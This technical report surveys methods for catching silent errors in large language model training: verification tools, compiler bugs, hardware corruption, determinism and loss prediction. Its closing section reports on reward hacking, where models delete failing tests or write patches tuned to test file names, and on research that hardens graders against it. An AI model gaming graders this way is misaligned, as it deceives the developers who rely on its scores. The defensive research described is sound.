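The two kinds of reference check in the first rows account for 29 of the silent problems. At least half of the silent problems, 16 or more, occurred in runs whose convergence checks found nothing wrong. The full runs still found most of the faults that stop a run. One model's memory use grew with the square of the text's length, and the model ran out of memory on the second step of training on a dataset whose longest text had 67,877 tokens. These counts come from Amazon's use of its own system and don't measure how many problems the system missed.

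### Two silent problems worked through

The faulty loading of gpt-oss-20b, which swapped the rows and columns of some matrices, shows why a check of dimensions is not enough. A small matrix behaves the same way:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

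Both results have two entries, so the next layer accepts either one and the program continues.

The correct starting loss, 1.48, means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 23%. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens would produce a loss of about 12.2. The wrongly loaded model had a higher loss than that, 17.08, because it gave high probability to wrong tokens.

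This run passed the convergence check, which tests stability, not the value of the loss. Someone who knew the correct starting loss would have seen the problem immediately, but a developer training a new model on new text may not know it. Amazon's agent found the fault by reading the conversion code, and the gradient comparison confirmed it.

The updates lost to rounding left an even fainter trace. In that run, the optimizer kept the weights in bfloat16. AdamW usually moves a weight by about the learning rate, here 0.000005. Consider a weight of about 0.02. Between 1/64 and 1/32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/8192 apart, or about 0.000122. The available values around 0.02 are

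0.019897, 0.020020, 0.020142

The computer stores 0.020020. Subtracting 0.000005 gives 0.020015, which the computer rounds back to 0.020020, the nearest value it can store. To change the stored value, an update would have to be larger than about 0.000061, half the gap to the next value, which is about 12 times the size of this update.

The lost updates add up because every step starts again from the same stored number. After 1,000 updates in the same direction, the weight should have fallen by 0.005, a quarter of its value, but it has not changed. An update of this size changes only weights smaller than about 0.002, because larger values are stored with too much space between them. This explains how 92% of the sampled weights could stay fixed while the rest kept changing.

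The usual fix is to keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision and apply the updates to that copy. Near 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000000002 apart, so the same update is more than 2,000 times the gap. Plumbline's optimizer check recalculates every update in 64-bit precision, which makes it easy to spot weights that should have changed but did not.

### Proving that the distributed plan is right

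Differential testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, whereas formal verification covers every input within its scope. Chip designers have long used formal verification to compare circuits. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the plan that determines what each processor computes and when the processors exchange results. It checks this plan against the model as a developer would write it for a single processor.

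TrainVerify replaces the numbers in both versions with symbols. A single processor might compute x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. In the distributed plan, processor A computes x₁w₁, processor B computes x₂w₂, and an all-reduce adds the two. A program called a solver then searches for inputs and weights that would make the versions differ. None exist here, so the versions are equivalent. If the plan lacks the all-reduce, processor A is left with only x₁w₁, and the solver can return a counterexample such as x₂ = w₂ = 1. Because the symbols stand for exact numbers, the comparison involves no rounding and needs no tolerance.

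The formulas for a whole model would be too long for any solver, so Lu and colleagues cut both versions into matching stages. They align the stages using a record, called lineage, of which slices on which processors make up each tensor of the original model. For each stage, the solver tries to prove that matching inputs lead to matching outputs. If it succeeds for every stage, the proofs combine into one that covers the whole computation, from the training data to the final gradients. Separate solvers can check the stages in parallel, which made checking a small example five times faster.

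A single stage can still contain millions of numbers, so TrainVerify also shrinks the tensors. In a matrix multiplication, every entry of the result comes from the same formula applied to a different row and column. Lu and colleagues prove that, for operations with this kind of regularity, two versions that agree on a small tensor also agree on a large one. The small tensor has to preserve the structure of the calculation. A sum, for example, needs at least two terms, because with only one there would be nothing to add and a missing addition would go unnoticed. As a result, making a model's layers 16 times wider hardly changes the time a proof takes. More layers and more processors do increase it:

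| Model | Weights | Processors in the plan | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

These proofs ran on one 32-core server with a lot of memory, so a team would not have to use its training cluster. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs from three frameworks, and TrainVerify caught each within a minute. TrainVerify also found new bugs in nnScaler, the framework it works with. In one, the plan split a text among processors, and each one processed its part as if it were the beginning of the text.

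The proof assumes that the single-processor model is correct, so a model with a wrongly defined layer would pass. It also assumes that the kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on a processor) match their definitions, and it does not cover the data. Because it does not account for rounding, it could not have detected the lost bfloat16 updates. Sometimes the plan also differs from the original model on purpose. To reduce communication, DeepSeek-V3 restricts which machines may process a token. For the proof, the user replaces this step with an unrestricted one, so the proof covers a slightly different program from the one that runs.

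TrainVerify also needs a framework that produces an explicit plan with a lineage record. Megatron-LM does not produce one, because its users write much of the parallel code by hand. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that few production frameworks keep such records and that solvers are too slow for everyday use. The paper's tool, Scalify, applies rules that preserve a calculation's meaning, such as replacing a divided multiplication and its all-reduce with a single multiplication, until both versions of the calculation have the same form. It processes identical layers only once, and it verified a Llama model with 405 billion weights in minutes. It also caught 17 of 19 recreated bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's frameworks.

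If Scalify lacks a rule it needs, it fails to verify a correct program, which wastes someone's time but does not let a bug through. Like TrainVerify, Scalify compares descriptions of a calculation, and the software that carries it out can still be wrong. Zulkifli and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a successful result rules out software bugs. Entangle, a 2026 tool that Wen and colleagues place in the same family, has a slightly different goal. It proves that a distributed model refines the original, which means the original's outputs can always be recovered from the distributed version's.

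### Comparing separate implementations

Plumbline's gradient comparison relies on each model's published code, usually from Hugging Face, and that code can contain mistakes too. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares Hugging Face's implementations with those in vLLM, a program for serving models quickly. The two often break the same calculation into different operations. For GPT-2, for example, one stores a matrix with its rows and columns swapped and uses a different multiplication command to compensate.

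The tool Emerge runs both implementations on the same input and looks for intermediate results that match. A match suggests a rule, such as "these two commands are equivalent if one matrix is transposed". Emerge tries to prove the rule with a solver. If the rule involves a kernel it cannot analyse, it tests the rule on random inputs instead. It then uses the accepted rules to connect larger and larger parts of the two programs until it reaches their outputs.

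Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems, which the developers confirmed. It relies partly on proof and partly on testing with random inputs, so it could miss a fault that those inputs rarely trigger. It also checks only the calculations a model performs when it answers, not the gradients. It can still strengthen a training test by giving a team more reason to trust the code used as a reference.

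### Errors from the compiler

A compiler translates a model's code into faster instructions for a particular processor, often by merging several operations into one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied the compiler in PyTorch, the framework that most language-model developers use. They examined 296 problem reports that PyTorch's developers had marked high priority in the year to April 2025. In 19.2% of them, the compiler had silently produced a model with wrong outputs. Only crashes were more common, by one report. One silent bug kept a model from the Olmo family from converging during training.

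Li and colleagues then classified 116 confirmed bugs of this kind. The most common type, with 25 cases, involved operations that change a tensor in place while another part of the program refers to the same memory. The compiler failed to track the shared memory and updated the wrong values.

Another type of bug appears only when a program runs repeatedly. In one example, a model was meant to return the next number from a list on each call. The correct outputs were 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but the compiled model returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because the compiler had reused an outdated version of the program. A test that calls the model once would miss this bug. A one-step comparison like TTrace's would also miss a similar bug that affected training only from the fifth step.

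In a study by Li and colleagues, five existing tools for testing compilers together found only 33.8% of the bugs in the benchmark, and they missed every bug from the stage at which the compiler first reads the model's code. Li and colleagues built AlignGuard, which uses a language model to rewrite existing tests so that they resemble the situations that triggered known bugs. It found 23 new bugs, and PyTorch's developers gave 14 of them high priority.

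Training teams can test a compiled model against the uncompiled version, which they already have. They can run both for several steps, vary the length of the text, and check that the gradients differ by no more than the measured noise. The uncompiled version is slower, but the test needs only a few steps.

### Choosing among the methods

It makes sense to run the quickest checks first. Sanity checks take about a second, so a team can run them after every change to the code. A one-step comparison needs a few processors and, on a small model, can take less than a minute. It is worth repeating whenever a library or the division of work among processors changes, even if the team's own code hasn't. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which half of the bugs between deep-learning libraries appeared in a different library from the one that caused them.

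A proof takes hours and makes most sense for the largest runs, where a mistake costs the most and a full-size reference run is impossible. Olmo 3's training cost about $49,000 a day at market rates, far more than a server costs for one night. Engineers' time is the larger expense. Lu and colleagues needed 32 hours to describe 40 operations for the solver, and a framework without lineage records would need much more work.

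Finding a trusted reference implementation is often harder than funding the check. For a released model with published code, a team can compare gradients directly against that code, as Amazon does. A team that designs its own architecture has no outside code to compare with, but it can write a plain single-processor version in high precision and use TTrace or TrainVerify to check the distributed program against it. This check relies on the plain version being correct. Having a second engineer program that version independently from the written design would catch more mistakes than another test of the same code.

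Sometimes even an established procedure has no suitable reference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Hugging Face implementation when Amazon tested it, so Plumbline gave no verdict on its layers. Wen and colleagues considered using DeepSeek's published inference code, but it doesn't compute gradients. They could also compare each setting with the framework's standard recipe, but a mistake in the new layers would affect both. Plumbline records this comparison but doesn't count it as a pass, which is a sensible rule for any team without a suitable reference.

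A short run at full size is still necessary, because small tests rarely reveal memory shortages or processors that wait for each other forever. It should include the longest texts in the training data and at least one stop and restart. A processor may still develop a fault weeks into training, and only checks during the long run can catch that.

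## Detecting errors while the model trains

### Loss and gradient norm

During a long run, teams mostly watch the loss and the gradient norm, which is the length of the vector formed by all the gradients:

$$\lVert g\rVert=\sqrt{g_1^2+g_2^2+\dots+g_n^2}$$

A jump in either number often means that training has become unstable. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a small open model whose first block of layers reached a gradient norm above 1,000 after about 2,000 steps. They replaced the suspected components one at a time, and the instability stopped when they removed the code that rounds the weights to 8 bits.

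Slow faults are much harder to see, because the loss of a healthy run also goes up and down. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, whose loss stopped improving for seven days before a developer noticed. The loss also gives few clues about the cause of a fault. In their March 2026 talk *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang still described the usual monitoring as coarse, noisy and too infrequent.

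### The BLOOM-176B error

The open model BLOOM-176B trained on 384 processors for three and a half months. Its engineers cut most layers into slices and gave each processor one slice. They didn't slice the LayerNorm layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, because these hold less than 1% of the weights. Each processor kept its own copy of the LayerNorm layers. All the copies had to receive the same updates, but in 2022 they drifted apart.

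The fault was in gradient clipping, a common safeguard against unstable steps. When the gradient norm exceeds a limit c, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by c/‖g‖. For the copied layers, the optimizer did this only on the first processor. Suppose the norm is 4 and the limit is 1, and one LayerNorm weight is 1 with a gradient of 0.2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the simplest optimizer gives

$$1-0.1\times\frac{0.2}{4}=0.995 \quad\text{on the first processor,}\qquad 1-0.1\times0.2=0.98\quad\text{on the others.}$$

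The next step starts from copies of the weights that already differ, and nothing corrects the difference. The loss looked normal, probably because each slice adapted to its own copy. The damage appears only when someone merges the slices into one file, which can hold only one version of each copied weight. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the error in a small model, where merging raised the validation loss by 1.14% after 2,000 steps and by 3.05% after 4,000.

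The BLOOM team found the error after 10 days, while investigating a different problem. By then the cluster had used about 92,000 processor-hours on a faulty run. The paper gives two figures for the repair, 9 days and 12 days. Michigan Engineering overstates the damage when it says the error left the final models unusable, because the team caught it before anyone used the model.

### Inferring rules from good runs

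Comparing the LayerNorm copies would have exposed the error at the first clipped step. The rule that these copies must match is an invariant, a condition that holds throughout a correct run. Engineers could write such rules by hand, but there are thousands of them and they change with every library update. TrainCheck instead infers them from small example programs that people believe to be correct.

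The tool first records which library functions each example program runs, in what order, and when the weights change. It stores a hash of each tensor because the tensors themselves would take too much space. It then generates candidate rules by filling in five templates, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this event always happens during that one", in every way that matches the recording at least once. For each candidate, it collects the cases where the rule holds and those where it fails, and searches for a condition that separates them. If it finds none, it discards the rule.

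For the BLOOM error, the candidate rule was that two weight tensors are equal. This is false for most pairs, and in the recorded example it held once for every 38 failures, so a method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the matching tensors were on different processors and that the framework had marked them as undivided. It therefore narrowed the rule to say that undivided weights must match across processors, which it could infer from a run on just two processors. When Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the error, clipping first took effect at the second step and TrainCheck raised an alarm at the third.

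In a test on 20 real silent errors, including 14 that its developers had not studied when designing it, TrainCheck detected 18. It detected each within one training iteration of the fault taking effect, and in 10 cases its report identified the exact cause. Monitors of loss, accuracy and gradient norm together detected two, both in models that had stopped learning altogether. The monitors used the same settings for every error, so a team that knows its own run might do a little better with them, but probably would not match TrainCheck.

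One of the two errors that TrainCheck missed made a run stop too early because the program miscalculated the number of steps. The other affected only the code that saves checkpoints, and the resume tests described in the previous section are better suited to catching that error. These experiments all ran on single servers, so they don't show how the tool behaves on thousands of processors.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate on 63 programs without known bugs. It stayed below 2% when they inferred the rules from five or six similar programs, and below 5% with two or three. Poorly chosen examples produce many more false alarms. When they applied rules from a single graph-analysis program to a language model that was failing to learn, 48 of the 100 reported violations were irrelevant. The reports were still useful because 33 of the genuine violations showed that the optimizer's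 update function had never run.

Six example programs yield about 3,000 rules, so the team checks only about 100 of the most useful ones during training. This usually slows a run by less than 2%, though runs of tiny models took up to 1.6 times as long. TrainCheck cannot follow compiled code, and compilers caused 8% of the 88 silent errors that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected from public reports. It also cannot measure how far two tensors differ, because it has only their hashes. If the example programs share a bug, the inferred rules will not flag it.

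### Faulty hardware

Some errors come from faulty processors that produce wrong results without raising an alarm, a problem called silent data corruption. Meta reported in 2025 that about one device in a thousand has such a fault, compared with one in a million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. A chip may work for months before it wears out, and then fail only at certain temperatures or with certain numbers.

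Corruption sometimes produces an invalid number, which spreads through the cluster when the processors combine their gradients in the all-reduce step, and training halts. A wrong but plausible gradient is worse because the all-reduce mixes it into the average and sends the same corrupted average to every processor. The copies of the weights still match, so TrainCheck's rule about undivided weights cannot detect the error.

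In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues studied 15 machines that had failed Amazon's hardware tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran identical training on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of operations, so that any difference had to come from the hardware. One machine showed no errors until step 450. In a single step, the corruption changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its norm. During pretraining, the loss curves looked the same on all the machines, but the weights on the faulty machines moved steadily away from those on the healthy ones.

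A model with different weights is not necessarily worse. When the team fine-tuned a model to answer questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from that model's no more than those of a model trained on the same data in another order. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of one task, and the resulting model scored zero. Each model was trained entirely on one faulty machine, which makes the effect larger than in a cluster with thousands of healthy machines. The tests were also short, so they provide little evidence about the effects of months of corruption.

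Testing hardware in advance can miss faulty GPUs, the processors most teams use for training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier ByteDance study in which the chip makers' diagnostic programs found about 70% of faulty GPUs. In the paper's own test, the diagnostics found only two of eight faulty GPUs. Those eight had already passed stress tests before entering the cluster, so the lower figure applies to faults that remain after screening.

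Many faults escape detection because they are intermittent. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. If that is the true rate, an engineer would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Another GPU passed every offline test after a reboot and failed again a month later.

### Checking a multiplication as it happens

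AEGIS, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University built, checks the real calculations while training continues. Most of them are matrix multiplications, for which a cheap check has existed for decades. Let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row. For a product AB, row i of the two sides below is the same sum with its terms grouped differently:

$$\sum_j\sum_k a_{ik}b_{kj}=\sum_k a_{ik}\sum_j b_{kj},\qquad\text{so}\qquad (AB)\mathbf{1}=A(B\mathbf{1})$$

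For example:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these two numbers gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}11\\15\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}41\\93\end{pmatrix}$$

If a faulty GPU returns 54 instead of 50, the second row of AB adds up to 97 instead of 93. Two errors that cancel within a row would go undetected. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns takes about n³ multiplications, while the right-hand side of the check takes only n². When n is 4,096, the check adds one multiplication for every 4,096 in the matrix product.

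Rounding in low-precision formats can make the two sides of the check disagree even when the hardware is working correctly, and it can hide small faults. For example, bfloat16 cannot represent odd numbers between 256 and 512, so a row whose true entries are 257 and 257 becomes 256 and 256. Its sum is 512, while the other side of the check gives 514. In a row of 4,096 entries of this size, rounding would typically shift the sum by about 37, so a fault that changed one entry by 10 could not be distinguished from rounding error.

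AEGIS avoids this problem by adding up the rows before the results are rounded. It can do this because the GPU's matrix units already keep their running totals in 32-bit precision and round them to bfloat16 only at the end. Lei and colleagues planted errors about as large as the usual discrepancy between the two 32-bit sums, and this version caught nearly all of them. A version based on the rounded results did as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

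A second check in AEGIS compares results that many training programs already calculate twice. To save memory, these programs discard intermediate results and recalculate them when computing the gradients. If the code is deterministic, both calculations must agree bit for bit, so AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each. This check covers operations that have no convenient row-sum rule. It also caught a memory fault in which one bit of a stored number flipped without triggering the memory's error correction.

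AEGIS works in two stages, because fully checking every suspicious number would slow training down. In the sensing stage, it compares the row sums immediately after a multiplication. If they differ by more than a threshold based on recent steps, it saves the most suspicious row and the inputs needed to recalculate it. The confirmation stage runs when the GPU is idle, as it often is while waiting for results from other processors. AEGIS then repeats the calculation and compares the result with the saved one bit for bit. Ordinary rounding is the same both times, so a difference points to a fault. For recomputed results, confirmation only requires comparing the two fingerprints.

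This method would miss a fault that made a GPU produce the same error each time, so it is only partly reassuring that all the faults Lei and colleagues observed were intermittent.

During 35 million GPU-hours of ByteDance's training, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss. AEGIS found 12 by comparing recomputed results and the other six through the row sums and related warnings. It checked only a sample of the multiplications, which kept the average slowdown to 0.86%. In tests, checking all of them slowed training by up to 2.6%. Other methods later found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS does not cover.

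Ma and colleagues at Amazon had less success with row sums. In 32-bit training, the sums regularly flagged errors on only one of the 15 faulty machines. This may be partly because the team based its threshold on a theoretical limit that allows for the worst possible rounding, while AEGIS bases its threshold on observed differences. They concluded that repeating calculations may be the most reliable approach, and AEGIS's 12 detections from recomputed results support that conclusion.

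### How many faults to expect

ByteDance's figures give a rough estimate for other runs. A run on 10,000 GPUs for 60 days takes

$$10{,}000\times60\times24=14.4\text{ million GPU-hours},\qquad 14.4\times\frac{18}{35}\approx7.4\text{ incidents}$$

Meta has published figures on interruptions in two large training jobs. Ma and colleagues cite six interruptions from silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 interruptions from corruption or numerical failures in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. The paper doesn't give the job's length, but the overall failure rate it reports implies about 74 days if each server holds eight GPUs.

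| Training | GPU-hours | Incidents | Expected in 14.4 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, with AEGIS | 35 million | 18 | 7.4 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | about 21 million | 6 | 4.2 |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | about 57 million | 37 | 9.4 |

The three estimates are closer than one might expect, given that Meta counted interruptions and most of ByteDance's incidents did not interrupt training. Meta's larger figure may also include numerical failures not caused by hardware. According to Ma and colleagues, Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models, but this can't be converted into a rate per processor without knowing how many processors Google used.

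All these estimates are less certain than they look, because incidents cluster on faulty devices. Every fault that AEGIS confirmed could recur on the same GPU, so the 18 incidents count as only 13 independent events. At that rate, the run in the example would include about five faulty GPUs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly three to nine, and each might cause one incident or a dozen. Salpekar and colleagues traced their 37 interruptions to seven servers.

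The rate also falls as a team removes bad hardware. ByteDance saw 13 of its incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second. In the example, the first-half rate would give about 11 incidents and the second-half rate about four. A new cluster is therefore likely to have more incidents than one that has already been through a long run.

Finding the faulty machine can take longer than noticing the fault. At Meta, investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped above 10 million, and engineers identified the server that had held them. Meta tests its whole fleet during maintenance, but a complete round takes 45 to 60 days, about as long as the run in the example. A faster tool runs short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days.

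### Runs that repeat bit for bit

AEGIS can compare results exactly only because ByteDance made the calculations it protects deterministic. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism (getting the same bits every time on the same machine and software) from reproducibility (getting the same bits on different hardware). Many training frameworks offer determinism, but reproducibility is much harder to achieve.

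To make a run deterministic, the software must always add numbers in the same order, so fast processors sometimes have to wait for slow ones. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, found that this cut the speed of the gradient calculation for attention by up to 37.9%. Rearranging the work made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. The slowdown over a whole run can be much smaller. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, cite 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core, which repeats a run exactly only if the set-up stays the same.

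Chips from different manufacturers round intermediate results differently, so fixing the order of additions is not enough to make their results match. CertiSum avoids the rounding by working with 4-bit numbers, which can take so few values that a 32-bit total can usually hold the sum of their products exactly. If nothing is rounded, the order of the additions doesn't matter. Rhyner and colleagues found that the sum was exact for 99.2% of the results in one test. CertiSum uses slower, exact code wherever it cannot confirm that the fast result is exact. A model with 8 billion weights came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips, although the test lasted only 200 steps.

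Donaghy and colleagues went furthest in making training reproducible. Anyone can repeat a step of OPEN-1B's training on a GPU, a CPU or an Apple computer and get the same bits. Training took more than five times as long as with standard software. To limit the slowdown, the team used 8-bit numbers, and the model's final loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit version trained on the same data.

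Serving has a similar problem because the software groups users' requests into batches, and batch size affects the order of the additions. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, a 2026 paper on reproducible AI systems, Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that redesigned code could give identical answers in 1,000 repeated runs. The redesign reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and the team behind SGLang, a serving program, later cut the loss to about 34%. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) nearly eliminated the loss by keeping the fast code and fixing only the few choices that depend on the batch.

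| What stays identical | System | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training runs on the same set-up | Megatron Core | 2% more time |
| Training on different numbers or makes of GPU | CertiSum | 11.8% to 60.5% more time on larger inputs |
| Training steps repeated on almost any hardware | OPEN-1B | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |
| Answers, whatever else is in the batch | Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long |

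For Olmo 3's $2.75 million training run, a 2% overhead for ordinary determinism would add $55,000, which is little compared with the cost of a lost week. Reproducibility across hardware would add $11 million if it made the run take five times as long. It therefore makes sense to use ordinary determinism for the whole run and reproducibility across hardware only where it is needed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large commercial model built with deterministic code in pretraining, later training and serving. The report describes the overhead as minimal but gives no figure.

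The main benefit of deterministic training is that a check no longer needs a tolerance. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which otherwise identical training runs differed by up to 2.9% in accuracy because of computational differences alone. Variation that large hides small faults, but in a deterministic run any difference is evidence of a fault. An engineer who sees the loss jump can load the last checkpoint and repeat the same steps on other machines of the same type. If the jump disappears, the hardware was probably at fault; if it returns, the cause is in the code, the data or the design of the model. Meta finds bad servers in a similar way, by running the same short training job on each and comparing the checkpoints.

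Exact agreement also helps in reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates the model's answers and another trains on them. The training program recalculates each token's probability, and the result should match the generating program's value. With standard settings, Xin and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 47.7% of the values matched bit for bit, depending on the set-up. In one experiment, training collapsed when the programs disagreed but stayed stable when they matched. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) had already achieved a match between programs that divide the model among different numbers of GPUs. Matching the programs doesn't help if the code that scores the answers is wrong. Outsiders can also repeat training steps to test a developer's account of a run, which is why Donaghy and colleagues accepted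 such a large overhead.

A deterministic training run repeats the same software bugs every time. BLOOM's copies would still have drifted apart, in exactly the same way on each run, so determinism supplements checks like TrainCheck's but does not replace them.

### Predicted loss as an alarm

A loss curve can be perfectly smooth and still too high. To notice this, a team needs to know what the loss should be, and it can estimate that from smaller runs. The loss of language models tends to fall in a regular way as the amount of computation C grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. A simple version is

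$$L(C)=E+kC^{-a}$$

where E is a floor that more computation cannot lower, and k and a come from fitting the curve to the small runs.

Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computation and reach losses of 2.50, 2.34 and 2.21. These invented figures fit a floor of 1.70, with the part above the floor shrinking by a fifth for every tenfold increase. For a run of 10,000 units, the prediction is

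$$1.70+0.80\times0.8^4\approx2.03$$

If earlier predictions were accurate to within 1%, a final loss of 2.10 would clearly indicate that something had gone wrong. A warning at the end comes too late to save the run, so the team also needs predictions for points along the way. These are harder to make because the loss in the middle of a run depends on how the learning rate changes, so the small runs have to follow the same learning rate schedule, scaled down.

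Even an accurate prediction can miss a serious fault. In this example, a fault that wasted 46% of the computation would raise the final loss by only 1%, because the curve is flat at this scale. The alarm would probably also miss most corrupted hardware, since the loss in Amazon's pretraining tests hardly changed while the weights drifted. It would also have missed BLOOM's error until someone merged the slices.

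A bug that was also present in the small runs is even harder to catch. The team fits its curve to faulty results, so a large run with the same bug matches the prediction. A missing end-of-reply token or a wrongly defined layer could go unnoticed at every size. To catch such bugs, the team can check the small runs against independent code before trusting the curve.

Some faults lower the loss, which makes the model seem to be doing better than predicted. This can happen when held-out text leaks into the training data, or when the data contains far more repetition than the team intended. Developers are less likely to investigate a loss that looks good, so the alarm should go off when the loss is too low as well as when it is too high.

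## Checking reinforcement learning environments and reward code

During pretraining, a loss that falls faster than predicted is a warning sign. In reinforcement learning, the team wants the score to rise and often hasn't predicted how fast it should, so a model that has found a way to cheat can look like one that is learning well.

An environment consists of a task, a simulated setting, such as a computer with some files on it, and a grader. One attempt at the task is an episode. The model reads the task, writes some reasoning, runs commands and stops. The grader then inspects the result, for instance by running tests on the program the model had to repair, and returns a number, the reward. In a common method, the model makes n attempts at the same task, and the training program moves the weights in the direction

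$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$$

Here yᵢ is everything the model wrote in attempt i, π(yᵢ) is the model's probability of writing that text, rᵢ is the reward, and r̄ is the average reward. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Suppose that one of eight attempts repairs the program, two delete the failing tests, and five achieve nothing. If the grader only checks whether any test fails, three attempts get a reward of 1 and five get 0. The average is 0.375, so each of the three gets a factor of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and two-thirds of the positive reinforcement goes to deleting tests. The only fault is in what the grader rewards, so Plumbline would find these gradients correct, the copies of the weights would match across processors, and a repeat run would give the same bits.

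Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for unintended methods before the July 2026 incident.

### Testing a task before training on it

A grader should reward every correct solution and nothing else. Running a reference solution through the grader shows only that one solution passes, and strict tests may reject others that are just as good. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. In at least 59.4% of those tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions. It therefore helps to have a model attempt each task from the instructions alone. If it never succeeds,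 someone has to find out whether the task is broken or just hard.

Checking whether a grader can be cheated requires an attacker that tries to cheat it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three leading models could cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the grading code. The models found a way on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a benchmark widely used by developers to compare models, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks.

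Zeng and colleagues first moved the grader to a separate machine that receives only a list of output files, so the model can no longer tamper with the grader directly. They then ran a loop in which one model reads the grading code and tries to score without doing the task, and another repairs the weakness the first one finds. A repair counts only if known good solutions still pass, a model starting afresh can still solve the task, and a reviewer agrees that the repair preserves the task. In one case, the whole working folder was still copied to the grading machine, so an attacker could submit its own tests in place of the real ones. The loop cut the list of output files to the one file that needed fixing.

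The results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks show what each step contributed, as a share of attempts:

| State of the environments | Ordinary attempts that pass | Successful cheating | Successful cheating with sight of the grading code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading machine | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, without the three checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
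| One repair, with the checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Without the checks, a single repair blocked more attacks but also more ordinary attempts. The full loop did better against attacks and lowered ordinary success by about two points. The loop used a weaker model than Opus 5, which suggests that a team can prepare environments for a model more capable than any it already has. But an attacker that could read the grading code still succeeded most of the time. A model in training usually can't read that code, though it gets a great many attempts.

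These figures rely on another model's judgement of which attempts were cheating. For 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan instead had a model write patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the bug, then ran each passing patch and the project's own fix on 6 to 12 inputs to compare their behaviour. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the patches, 22.4% of the tasks had a passing patch that behaved differently from the real fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. One patch set the security options only for the exact file names that appear in the test.

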